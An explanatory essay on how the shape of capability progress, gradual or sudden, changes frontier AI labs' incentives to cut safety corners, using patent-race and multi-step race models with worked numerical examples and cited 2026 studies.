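# How the shape of capability progress changes incentives in frontier AI races

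## What a technology race is and what shape of progress means

A technology race is a contest to develop something new in which the largest reward goes to whoever develops it first. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, at first to explain how much firms spend on research that ends in a patent. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to companies building artificial intelligence (AI). If each company values first place above second and second above third, they argued, it has a reason to sacrifice other things for speed, for example by spending less on making its system safe.

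Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. On September 29, 2026, all five and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the signatories develop AI.

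Some heads of these labs say they want to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. But a lab that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off when they refuse than if they had cooperated.

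Corner-cutting here means giving up testing, safeguards or safety research to move faster. How much a lab gains from it depends on its rivals. It may also depend on whether the technology advances in many small steps or a few large jumps.

### The parts of a race

A model of a race must specify who competes, what they choose, how far apart they are, what they can win and how much they see of one another. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, and Gan's main example has three labs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two competing states, so its results apply to companies only by analogy.

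Effort is whatever a competitor can increase to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and a firm's capability at any date is the sum of its past speeds. Gan's labs divide their compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity, between serving customers, research on capability and research on safety. A chip that runs safety experiments cannot train the next model at the same time, so safety research slows capability progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise assumes that disregard for safety makes advanced AI "faster and easier" to build. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety helps a company advance less than the same money would elsewhere, so safety work may still help it advance.

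A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead, measured in capability or in months, and the same lead can look very different in the two units. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes about 15 of those months to reach the middle of the capability scale. A rival three months behind on the same path would therefore still have half the scale to cover when the leader finished, though a year earlier the same three months had been a much smaller gap in capability. Industry leaders usually describe leads in months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months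 ahead of Chinese models.

A competitor can also lead in something other than the models themselves. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of competing economies, tracks gaps in technology, deployment and hardware separately. Wide deployment can generate the experience and money to improve the technology, which makes a modest early lead compound. But if knowledge spreads quickly enough, followers catch up.

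The prize structure is how a race's rewards are divided among the winner, the runner-up and the rest. Roussel and colleagues express it as a number from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, a winner-take-all race in which everyone else gets nothing. Askell and colleagues assume only that the winner gets more than the others. They concede that even this may not hold, because a latecomer can build on the front-runner's research and enter a market whose customers and rules are better understood.

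A race may also be perpetual, with companies competing to stay ahead rather than to reach an endpoint, as Askell and colleagues describe. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of race. In their model, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. The firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls by less when its rival makes the same progress, so both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

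Latecomers who build on other people's research benefit from a spillover, which is knowledge that one competitor pays for and that makes its rivals' progress cheaper or faster. Gan works out the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead. Real releases fall well short of this because they come late and labs keep some research private.

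Slowing down is riskier for a lab when it cannot see its rivals' progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer the lag between development and deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual slowdown.

### Gradual and sudden progress

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its previous trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its record of chess programs shows a jump of a little over five years in 2007.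 Its wider historical survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one interesting measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones.

In a race, a step in capability should be measured against the gap between rivals rather than in years of past progress, because what matters is whether the step can change who leads. Progress is gradual, or continuous, when capability rises in many steps, each small compared with the usual gap between rivals. It is sudden, or discontinuous, when capability rises in a few steps, each large enough to overturn or create a lead at once. A jump equal to six months of earlier progress would hardly stand out in AI Impacts' survey, but it would put the second lab in front if the leader were only three months ahead. If the leader were three years ahead, the same jump would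 leave the order unchanged.

Progress can also be fast without being sudden. Askell and colleagues note that AI could improve continuously and still extremely rapidly, as in Gan's 18-month scenario, where half the gain comes in the last three months. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's version of continuity, that AI which is "merely very powerful" will come before AI which is incredibly powerful, and adds that the definition does not require years between the two. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates how a steep but continuous rise can look like a jump from far enough away. Comparing the duration of the rise with the leader's lead settles some of the ambiguous cases. If the leader completes the rise before the next lab begins it, the rise is a jump for the purposes of their race, however smooth the curve.

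The two words cover four things that can vary separately. One is the size of a step, which determines how large a lead it can overturn.

The shape of progress also includes how uncertain its timing is. A big step can come on a foreseeable date, such as when a much larger data center opens, or it can come unpredictably. Many small steps tend to make the total time more predictable, because slow stretches and quick ones partly cancel out. If a breakthrough takes 36 months on average, and its chance of arriving in the next month stays the same however long the work has gone on, then the standard deviation of its arrival time, the usual measure of spread, is also about 36 months. If the same progress instead takes 36 independent steps of this kind, averaging a month each, the standard deviation falls to 6 months.

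The models also differ in whether firms earn income during the race. Gan leaves sales to customers out of the labs' payoff, so only the final prize counts. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn throughout, so in a disaster they would lose a business they already have. This second assumption fits gradual progress more naturally, because firms can sell each small improvement. But a company can also sell steadily better products for years while it waits for one unpredictable breakthrough that decides the market.

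Finally, the shape of progress may affect whether small failures give warning before large ones. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that slow development lets people experiment with weaker systems before any system can cause a catastrophe, though the lessons hold only if stronger systems fail in similar ways. According to *takes on takeoff*, a jump in capability may leave little or no time between a warning and disaster. Askell and colleagues connect this to incentives because customers and courts punish a company after something has gone wrong, which does little good if the first serious failure is a catastrophe or the law cannot keep pace with the technology.

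### When cutting corners pays

A simple condition ties these pieces together. Suppose a lab wins the race with chance p, and its system is sound, meaning free of disastrous flaws, with chance q. The winner of a race with a sound system earns V. The loser earns L if the rival's system is sound, which happens with chance r. If the winning system fails, everybody gets nothing. The lab can then expect

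p × q × V + (1 − p) × r × L.

Cutting corners raises p and lowers q, so the lab does it when the gain from the higher p outweighs the loss from the lower q. Roussel and colleagues use a similar setup whose three outcomes are a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. Amodei also sees q as partly a matter of choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends partly on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

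The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real lab. V is 100, and a careful lab has p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Cutting corners lowers q to 0.8. The rival stays careful, so r = 0.9.

| Chance of winning after cutting corners | Loser earns (L) | Careful lab expects | Corner-cutting lab expects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 45 | 48 | Cut corners |
| 0.6 | 60 | 72 | 69.6 | Stay careful |
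| 0.52 | 0 | 45 | 41.6 | Stay careful |

In the first row, the lab gives up some safety for a better chance at the only prize. A decent prize for second place reverses that decision once L reaches about 33, because the lab now has something to lose by winning with a worse system. In the last row, the winner again takes everything, but rushing doesn't improve the lab's chance of winning enough to justify giving up safety.

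When L is zero, a lab gains from cutting corners if p rises by a larger factor than q falls. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a factor of 1.125, a lab at p = 0.5 has to raise p above about 0.56. A lab at p = 0.9 would need a chance above 1, so it stays careful. An outsider at p = 0.05 needs only about 0.057. Roussel and colleagues find the same asymmetry for some parameter values in their model, where the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

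Suppose the rival has the same choice, and its haste lowers the first lab's chance of winning by 0.1. With L at zero, a lab that stays careful while its rival cuts corners expects 36, but it expects 40 if it cuts corners too. Both labs therefore cut corners and expect 40 each, when they could expect 45 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline. With L at 60, the dilemma narrowly disappears, because a lab facing a hasty rival expects 64.8 if it is careful and 64 if it also rushes.

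Treating a disaster as worth zero makes cutting corners look more attractive than it would if a disaster counted as a loss. Roussel and colleagues allow that loss to exceed the whole value of winning. In the first row of the table, cutting corners raises the overall chance of disaster from 10 to 16 percent, since either lab's system may be the one that fails. A lab that counts a disaster as a loss of more than 50, half the value of the prize, would stay careful even though the loser of the race gets nothing.

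The shape of progress enters this condition mainly through p, and its effect depends on the size of the lead. If steps are small and the leader is well ahead, saving a month hardly changes any lab's odds of winning. If the labs are almost level, even a small step may decide who is in front. How much that is worth depends on the decisiveness of the race, which is how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. A large jump gives a lab that is far behind a chance it would not otherwise have, but a shortcut changes p only if haste makes that lab noticeably more likely to be the one that jumps. Warnings also affect q, because a lab can fix what it has seen fail.

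The prize structure determines V and L. Spillovers affect both sides of the condition. They help rivals catch up, which shrinks the gain in p, and they let the loser share in what the winner has learned, which raises L and may lower V. In Gan's case of complete and immediate sharing among three equal labs, p stays at one third whatever any of them does, so a shortcut lowers q without improving anyone's odds.

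## Patent-race models decided by one breakthrough

The earliest models of research races assume an extreme form of sudden progress. A single discovery decides the race, nobody knows when it will come, and no partial results show who is doing well in the meantime. The winner gets a patent, which is the exclusive right to its invention. Applied to AI, these models show how hard companies would push if winning depended on one unpredictable breakthrough.

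### A race without memory

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm buys a rate of discovery, h. A firm with h = 0.1 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of success in any year and would take ten years on average if it worked alone. The first discovery ends the race, and the other firms get nothing.

A firm's chance of making the breakthrough in a given year depends on how much it spends, not on how long it has been trying. In this memoryless race, a firm that has failed for nine years has the same chance next year as a new firm that spends the same amount.

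Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model under the same main title, changed how firms pay. Loury's firms pay everything at the start. Lee and Wilde's firms also pay a running cost every year until somebody succeeds. Leaving out any fixed cost of entry, firm i, which has one rival j, can expect

(h_i × W − x_i) / (r + h_i + h_j).

Here W is the value of the prize on the day of discovery, x_i is what firm i spends per year, and h_i and h_j are the two firms' rates of discovery. The discount rate r measures how much less a firm values money for each year it has to wait. The numerator is the firm's average net gain per year while the race lasts. Dividing by the denominator converts this yearly gain into a present value, much as dividing a permanent income by the interest rate does. The denominator includes both discovery rates because the race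 and the spending stop as soon as either firm succeeds.

Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 0.1, and a firm that wants the rate h must spend 400h² a year, so that doubling its speed costs four times as much. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives a simple rule for the firm's best choice:

800h = 100 − the firm's expected payoff.

The left side is the cost of a little more speed. The right side is the firm's gain at the moment of discovery, which is the 100 it collects minus the value of still being in the race. Since the firms are identical, h_j equals h_i, and the rule becomes 1200h² − 20h − 10 = 0. The positive solution is h = 0.1. Each firm spends 4 a year and expects a payoff of 20, and the breakthrough arrives after five years on average.

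### How rivals change each firm's effort

Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, while Lee and Wilde found that it invests more. The table shows both cases for the same prize and discount rate, assuming a one-off cost of 1000h² in Loury's version. The two cost formulas are not comparable in size, so only the direction of change matters.

| Number of firms | Loury: each firm's h | Loury: each firm pays at the start | Lee and Wilde: each firm's h | Lee and Wilde: each firm pays per year |
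|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 12.5 | 0.087 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 11.2 | 0.100 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 9.3 | 0.107 | 4.6 |

In Loury's model, each firm pays the full cost of its research up front and cannot recover it. An extra rival lowers the chance that this investment will pay off, so each firm invests less and works more slowly. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays as it goes and stops when the race ends. An extra rival shortens the race and makes staying in it less valuable, so each firm has less to lose by ending it and works faster.

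The contradiction is smaller than it looks because, as Vickers (1985) notes in his Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, the comparison is between a one-off payment and a yearly one. A firm that spends more per year may still spend less in total, because the race is shorter. In the example, the present value of a firm's expected spending over the whole race falls from 16.2 when it is alone to 13.3 with one rival and 10.9 with two. Discovery comes sooner with more firms in both versions.

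Vickers also combined the two kinds of cost in a model where firms pay for laboratories at the start and pay researchers until one firm succeeds. Even after some simplification, extra rivals could make each firm hurry more or less. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since data centers are largely sunk costs while salaries and rented chips are running costs. These models therefore can't be used to predict, in general, whether another competitor makes each lab hurry more.

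The models agree more closely that, for a fixed number of firms, each firm works faster than a joint owner of all of them would choose, however it pays for research. If one owner controlled both firms in the Lee and Wilde example, it would run each at h = 0.072 instead of 0.1. Their combined spending would fall from 8 to 4.2 a year, and the average wait for the breakthrough would grow from five years to 6.9. Their combined value would rise from 40 to 42.

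Competing firms overspend because part of what each gains from speed is taken from its rival. If one firm makes a discovery in March that its rival would have made in June, the world gets it three months earlier, but the winner collects the entire prize. *Distributional Competition* (2026) describes the same gap between private and social gains in a more general model, where firms choose how to spread their chances of a breakthrough over time. A planner would count only how much sooner the breakthrough arrives than it would have from rivals.

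Loury identified another source of waste. When research has increasing returns at first, so that small efforts are inefficient, too many firms join the race, because firms keep entering until expected profit falls to zero. Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980, but according to Vickers, whether too many firms enter in their model depends on the case. Both comparisons assume that the prize reflects the discovery's value to society. If the public gains much more than the winner can collect, competing firms may do too little research.

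### How the prize sets the pace

The gap between winning and losing determines how much of a firm's effort comes from rivalry. Suppose the loser receives L at the moment its rival succeeds. In the Lee and Wilde race, the firm now increases its speed until

(cost of a little more speed) × (r + h_i + h_j) = rW + x_i + h_j(W − L).

The term rW is the benefit of getting the prize sooner, and x_i is the spending the firm saves by ending the race sooner. The last term is the benefit of beating the rival, which is the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs multiplied by the rival's chance of winning per unit of time. In the example, the three terms are 10, 4 and 10 when the winner takes everything. They are 6, 1 and 1 when the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, so the benefit of beating the rival falls by 90%.

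| Winner gets | Runner-up gets | Each firm's h | Each firm spends per year | Average wait (years) | Each firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 79 | 21 | 0.072 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.050 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.039 | 0.6 | 12.7 | 18.5 |

A split of 79 to 21 makes the two competing firms move at the speed a joint owner would choose. The runner-up's 21 equals what each firm expects from continuing the race, so a rival's success neither hurts nor helps a firm. Stewart (1983), in *Noncooperative Oligopoly and Preemptive Innovation without Winner-Take-All*, similarly proved that when firms explore for a valuable resource, one particular division of the profits makes them explore at the rate a jointly managed cartel would choose, and that this division always leaves something for the losers.

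Sharing more than that makes the firms slower than is best for them. At 60 to 40, they expect to earn no more than in the winner-take-all race, because the money they save only makes up for the extra five years of waiting. At an equal split, each firm earns the same whoever succeeds, so it leaves part of the work to the other. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, warn that letting later inventors share the market can turn a race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplication. They prefer winner-take-all in a broad set of cases, especially in highly innovative industries. But they treat weaker incentives to innovate as a drawback, while someone who thinks AI companies are moving too fast to be safe might welcome the delay.

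Firms still put in effort when they split the prize equally, because each wants its half early. Similarly, in Gan's AI model, when the commercial prize doesn't depend on arrival dates, competition for it gives a lab no reason to hurry, but impatience still does.

Sharing the prize may even increase effort if luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are fairly common. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, studied contests in which prizes depend on rank and performance is partly luck. Giving everything to the winner produces the most total effort when very large strokes of luck are rare enough. When luck is heavy-tailed, spreading the prize over more ranks produces more effort, because a large stroke of luck usually decides who comes first and a contestant's extra work seldom changes that. Heavy-tailed luck resembles sudden progress, so a shared prize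 might calm a gradual race but intensify a sudden one. However, the result depends on contestants having no control over their own luck. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let contestants choose how risky to be as well as how hard to work, and found that winner-take-all again produced the most effort. This second result is more relevant to AI labs, which have some choice between safe improvements and long shots.

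### Incumbents against challengers

The models so far assume identical firms. In practice, one firm often already sells a product that the breakthrough would replace, and economists disagreed about whether that makes it try harder.

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument suggests that an incumbent monopolist tries less hard to innovate than a newcomer would. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, illustrates this with a monopolist that faces no competition for either the old technology or the new one. If its current business is worth 50 and an invention would raise that to 100, the monopolist gains 50. A newcomer with no existing business would gain the full 100 from the same monopoly. The incumbent gains less because the innovation displaces profits it already earns, which is known as the replacement effect.

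Gilbert and David Newbery had shown in 1982 that the comparison changes when a challenger could make the invention instead. Their model treats the race as an auction in which the firm willing to spend the most gets the patent. Suppose the incumbent's business will be worth 100 if it wins. If the challenger wins, the two will share the market, with 40 for the incumbent and 30 for the challenger. The incumbent will then pay up to 60 for the patent and the challenger only up to 30. In general, the incumbent outbids the challenger whenever monopoly profit exceeds the two firms' combined profits, as it usually does because competition lowers prices. Buying the patent is a form of preemption, since the incumbent innovates to stop a rival from doing so first.

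Jennifer Reinganum answered in 1983 with a race of Lee and Wilde's kind. The incumbent earns a steady profit from its old product until somebody makes the discovery. The innovation is drastic, meaning so much better than the old product that its owner takes the whole market. Suppose the old product earns 5 a year, and keep the prize of 100 and the costs from the earlier example. The incumbent then chooses h = 0.078 and the challenger 0.098, so the challenger wins 56 percent of the time. The incumbent works more slowly because any breakthrough, including its own, ends the 5 a year it already earns. Reinganum (1984) wrote in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that the incumbent will patent the innovation "less often than not".

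The two models make different assumptions about the shape of progress. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, a firm's spending determines exactly when it will make the breakthrough. An incumbent that holds back doesn't keep its old profits for longer, because the challenger will still make the breakthrough on the date it has paid for. In Reinganum's race, spending only raises the chance of a breakthrough at any given time, so an incumbent that spends less can expect to keep its old profits for longer.

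The result of Reinganum's race reverses if the innovation is smaller and leaves the loser in the market. With the same figures as in the auction (100, 40 and 30), the incumbent chooses h = 0.055, the challenger chooses 0.034, and the incumbent wins 62 percent of the time. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) likewise credits Reinganum with showing that the motive to preempt is strongest when the innovation is not drastic. So a leading AI lab would have most reason to hurry when the next advance is modest and a rival could use it to enter its market, while a challenger would have most reason to hurry when the next advance is unpredictable and would make the leader's models obsolete.

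The shape of progress explains only part of the dispute. Vickers points out that the two models also differ in the order of moves. Gilbert and Newbery in effect let the incumbent commit its spending before the challenger responds, while Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. In 1984 Gilbert and Newbery constructed an example with simultaneous choices and no technological uncertainty in which the challenger was still more likely to win. Vickers concludes that uncertainty and the order of moves both matter, and that neither order is fully convincing when each firm decides only once.

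Preemption also becomes expensive when there are several ways into a market. Vickers considers an incumbent that must win every patent in a set to keep a challenger out. In the auction example, it would have to pay 30 for each patent, while keeping its monopoly is worth 60. Winning two patents would use up the entire gain, and with three the incumbent is better off letting the challenger in. A leading AI developer is in a similar position if there are many ways to build a competitive model.

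*Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* notes that leaders are predicted to invest less than followers when the number of firms is fixed, but more when new firms can enter freely. It argues that both predictions may change when firms share the rewards. Reinganum's prediction that leaders invest less has some support from real markets, including the disk-drive makers that Lerner (1997) studied in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*.

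### Leads and dangers outside the models

In a memoryless race, a firm's chance of discovery depends only on its current spending, so no firm can be ahead. A firm that spends more may have a higher rate of discovery, but it loses that advantage the day it stops, and a rival that matches its spending is immediately its equal. Vickers writes that these are "not models of races, for in races past efforts do matter". The earlier prediction that firms compete vigorously until one of them gets the patent follows from the memoryless assumption, according to Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Firms keep competing because none can get far enough ahead to relax or far enough behind to give up.

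In the version of the model that Reinganum built in 1981 and 1982, firms can change their effort during the race, and effort rises over time. Vickers traced the rise to two unusual assumptions, a fixed date on which the race ends and a prize that firms don't discount even though they discount their costs. With a discounted prize and a distant enough end date, effort settles at the constant level found in Lee and Wilde's model. Each day of the race is then the same as the one before until someone succeeds, so a shortcut is worth as much on the first day as on any later one, and the temptation to skip tests doesn't peak near the end.

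The standard versions also assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others'. But AI labs that train similar models with similar methods may well succeed or fail together. Vickers found that when firms' luck is more closely linked, fewer stay in the race, and those in it try harder only under some conditions.

In these models, moving faster costs money but carries no danger. Suppose we extend the Lee and Wilde example so that one firm can raise its h from 0.10 to 0.11 by skipping tests, with no extra spending, while its rival carries on as before. The firm's expected payoff would rise from 20 to 22.6. Even if skipping tests created a chance that its breakthrough would fail, ending the race with no payoff for anyone, the firm would still gain as long as that chance stayed below about 7 percent. This calculation counts only the firm's own payoff, not harm to the public or any damage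 to its rival's existing businesses. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that second kind of loss to the patent race by letting one firm's advance permanently destroy both firms' profits.

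## Patent-race models run in many steps

When a breakthrough takes several steps, the firm that has finished more of them is closer to the prize, unlike in a memoryless race, and both firms can react to that lead. In the 1980s, economists modeled such races to find out whether the firm behind would quit, slow down or gamble. Its choice also affects the leader, which has less reason to rush without an active rival.

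### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) shows that a very small lead can decide a patent race. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. All firms work at the same speed, so the one that started first always has the better chance. The prize is large enough to cover one firm's research but not two firms'. A head start of a single day then keeps the second firm out, even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good.

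The argument works backwards from the end of the race. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile as a firm gains experience. With enough experience, a firm will finish the race whatever its rival does. The leader reaches that level first, at which point the follower would still expect a loss and would have to quit. The follower can foresee this from the start, so it never enters. This reasoning holds only if the race is too expensive for two firms and the follower has no way to get ahead.

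In another of their models, firms advance in small steps and luck plays no part. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's position only after the period ends. If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both take two steps. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

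The outcome is harder to determine when the gap is exactly one step. Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 5 and a sprint of two steps costs 12. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would take a single step, but then the follower could sprint and tie. Each firm therefore randomizes. The leader sprints 76 percent of the time, while the follower sprints 14 percent of the time and otherwise quits. The leader's expected payoff is 88 and the follower's is zero. If both had two steps to go, each would expect 38. Moving one step ahead is therefore worth 50 to a tied firm, or half the prize, which would give it a strong incentive to take a shortcut that gains that step.

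The delay in seeing a rival's progress keeps followers in the race, because a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower keeps racing. If firms could see each other's progress immediately, they would compete only when exactly level. A larger prize makes level firms sprint for longer, but it doesn't bring a follower that is two steps behind back into the race. Hidden progress also makes a mutual slowdown more tempting to break, as in Fudenberg and Koh's AI model.

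Luck can keep followers in the race too. In a two-stage version, firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable product. The less experienced firm may make that invention first and leapfrog its rival, which may then quit. But the follower may stay only for a limited time. Once the leader has enough first-stage experience, it will no longer quit even if the follower makes the preliminary invention first, so the follower has less to gain from trying.

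In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), firms choose how far to move each turn. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both firms and a move of distance d costs d². A firm can then afford to finish in one move from any distance up to 10. If the leader is 9 from the finish and the follower is 11 away, the follower spends nothing, because it cannot afford to finish at once and any smaller move would let the leader finish next. The leader can then take three moves of 3, which cost 27 in total, instead of one move of 9, which costs 81. If the follower were also within 10, whichever firm moved first would go straight to the finish.

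In the general model, a firm that is behind can still be the favorite if it values the prize more, is more patient or works more efficiently. Vickers also showed that an incumbent that only wants to stop its rival from winning may deter a challenger, even one that is closer to the finish, works more efficiently and values the prize more. As the time between moves shrinks, the set of positions in which both firms have a chance shrinks to almost nothing. Where progress is this predictable, the winner of most races is settled before they start, and that firm can proceed at its own pace.

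### How effort changes with the gap

Research is rarely that predictable. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) keeps Lee and Wilde's random discoveries but requires a firm to make two of them, one after the other, to win. The table extends the earlier example to this race, with a prize of 100, a discount rate of 0.1 and a cost of 400h² a year for a discovery rate of h. The last column shows how much a firm's expected payoff rises when it completes its next step.

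| Firm's position | Its h | Spends per year | Expects | Value of its next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 0.032 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| One step ahead | 0.089 | 3.1 | 29.2 | 70.8 |
| One step behind | 0.024 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Level with one step left | 0.100 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 |

The follower stays in the race after falling behind, but it slows down because its next step would only bring it level. If it catches up, it works more than four times as fast as it did when behind, and the former leader speeds up too. Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works faster than the follower and that both speed up when the follower catches up. They could not prove how firms react when one first pulls ahead, because examples exist in either direction. In most of their simulations the leader sped up, as it does here.

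A fixed cost can still drive the follower out. Suppose each active firm must also pay 0.25 a year, one-sixteenth of its peak research spending. Completing a step then costs at least 20 on average, but catching up with the leader is worth only about 19, so the follower quits.

In Vickers's thesis, the race works like a tug-of-war, in which the first firm to get a certain number of steps ahead wins. How hard each firm works depends on the gap between them. A firm one step ahead works as hard as it did when the two were level, while its rival works half as hard. At two steps, the leader's effort falls to a half of its level-race effort and the follower's to an eighth. At three steps, the figures are an eighth and a sixty-fourth. These responses make early leads hard to reverse. If winning requires a ten-step lead, a firm one step ahead wins about 80 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent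 if both firms always worked equally hard.

Vickers concluded from this model that if the same distance is divided into more steps, the effort firms make at any given lead falls toward zero. A lead of one step may become a lead of three, which is enough to discourage the follower and let the leader relax. With finer steps, firms therefore race hard mainly when they are almost level.

A tug-of-war has no fixed finish, so Vickers also solved a model of a race to complete three steps. Both firms work hardest when each has one step left. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader works at 57 percent of that peak and the follower at 38 percent, and the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. If the follower instead has three steps left, their efforts fall to 25 and 10 percent of the peak, and the leader wins 94 percent of the time. Being close to the rival can increase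 effort more than being close to the finish does. For example, against a rival with three steps left, a firm works harder when it has two steps left than when it has one.

Vickers called this result tentative because it relies on one particular cost formula. Harris and Vickers published more general versions in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader again puts in more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. In the model with a separate position for each firm, this holds only under certain conditions. *Racing Under Uncertainty* finds that followers are also discouraged in some cases when progress is fully continuous. A laboratory test of the model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for it.

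### How the number of steps changes the value of haste

The following example doesn't come from any of these papers. It holds effort fixed to isolate the effect of the number of steps. Two firms must complete the same course, made up of equal steps that each take a random amount of time. The average time for the whole course is the same however many steps it has. If one firm has *a* steps left and the other has *b*, the first firm wins if it completes at least *a* of the next *a* + *b* − 1 steps taken by either firm. When both are equally fast, each firm has a 50 percent chance of completing each of those steps. If cutting corners makes one firm 10 percent faster, its chance rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 52 percent.

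| Steps in the course | Careful firm 10% of the course ahead wins | Level firm wins if it cuts corners | Firm 10% behind: careful → cutting corners | Firm 30% behind: careful → cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% | 50% → 52% | 50% → 52% |
| 10 | 59% | 58% | 41% → 49% | 23% → 29% |
| 100 | 77% | 75% | 23% → 47% | 1% → 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 1% → 41% | 0% → 0% |

The rival stays careful in every case in the table. The one-step race is memoryless, so the leads in the first row have no effect. With more steps, luck matters less, and a small difference in position or speed has more influence on who wins.

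This makes cutting corners far more rewarding for firms that are level. In the winner-take-all example with a prize of 100, a careful lab in a level race expects 45, and shortcuts lower the chance of a sound system from 0.9 to 0.8 however many steps the race has. If the lab cuts corners while its rival doesn't, its expected payoff falls to 42 in a one-step race but rises to 47 with ten steps, 60 with 100 and 79 with 1,000.

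A firm that is behind benefits only if the extra speed can close the gap. By the time the leader finishes, a firm that is 10 percent faster covers 1.1 times the leader's remaining distance. It can therefore expect to catch up only if the gap is at most about 9 percent of its own remaining distance. A firm that starts 10 percent behind is just outside this range, so its chance of winning the 1,000-step race rises to 41 percent but stays below half. For a firm that starts 30 percent behind, the same shortcut barely improves its chance.

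The leader's best choice depends on what the follower does. In the 1,000-step race, a leader that is 10 percent ahead wins 99 percent of the time against a careful follower, so it has no reason to give up safety. If the follower cuts corners, the leader's chance of winning drops to 59 percent unless it cuts corners too. With the payoffs above, the follower cuts corners whatever the leader does, so the leader also cuts corners. Their odds of winning return to what they were, but both systems are less safe. The leader's expected payoff falls from 89 to 79, and the follower's from 1 to 0.9.

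When the gap is too wide for a shortcut to close, the leader can ignore the follower and stay careful. The follower's choice is less clear. Its system matters only if it wins, which is unlikely, so in this calculation carelessness brings it almost no harm or benefit. Even a slight risk of losing customers or being fined should therefore be enough to keep it careful.

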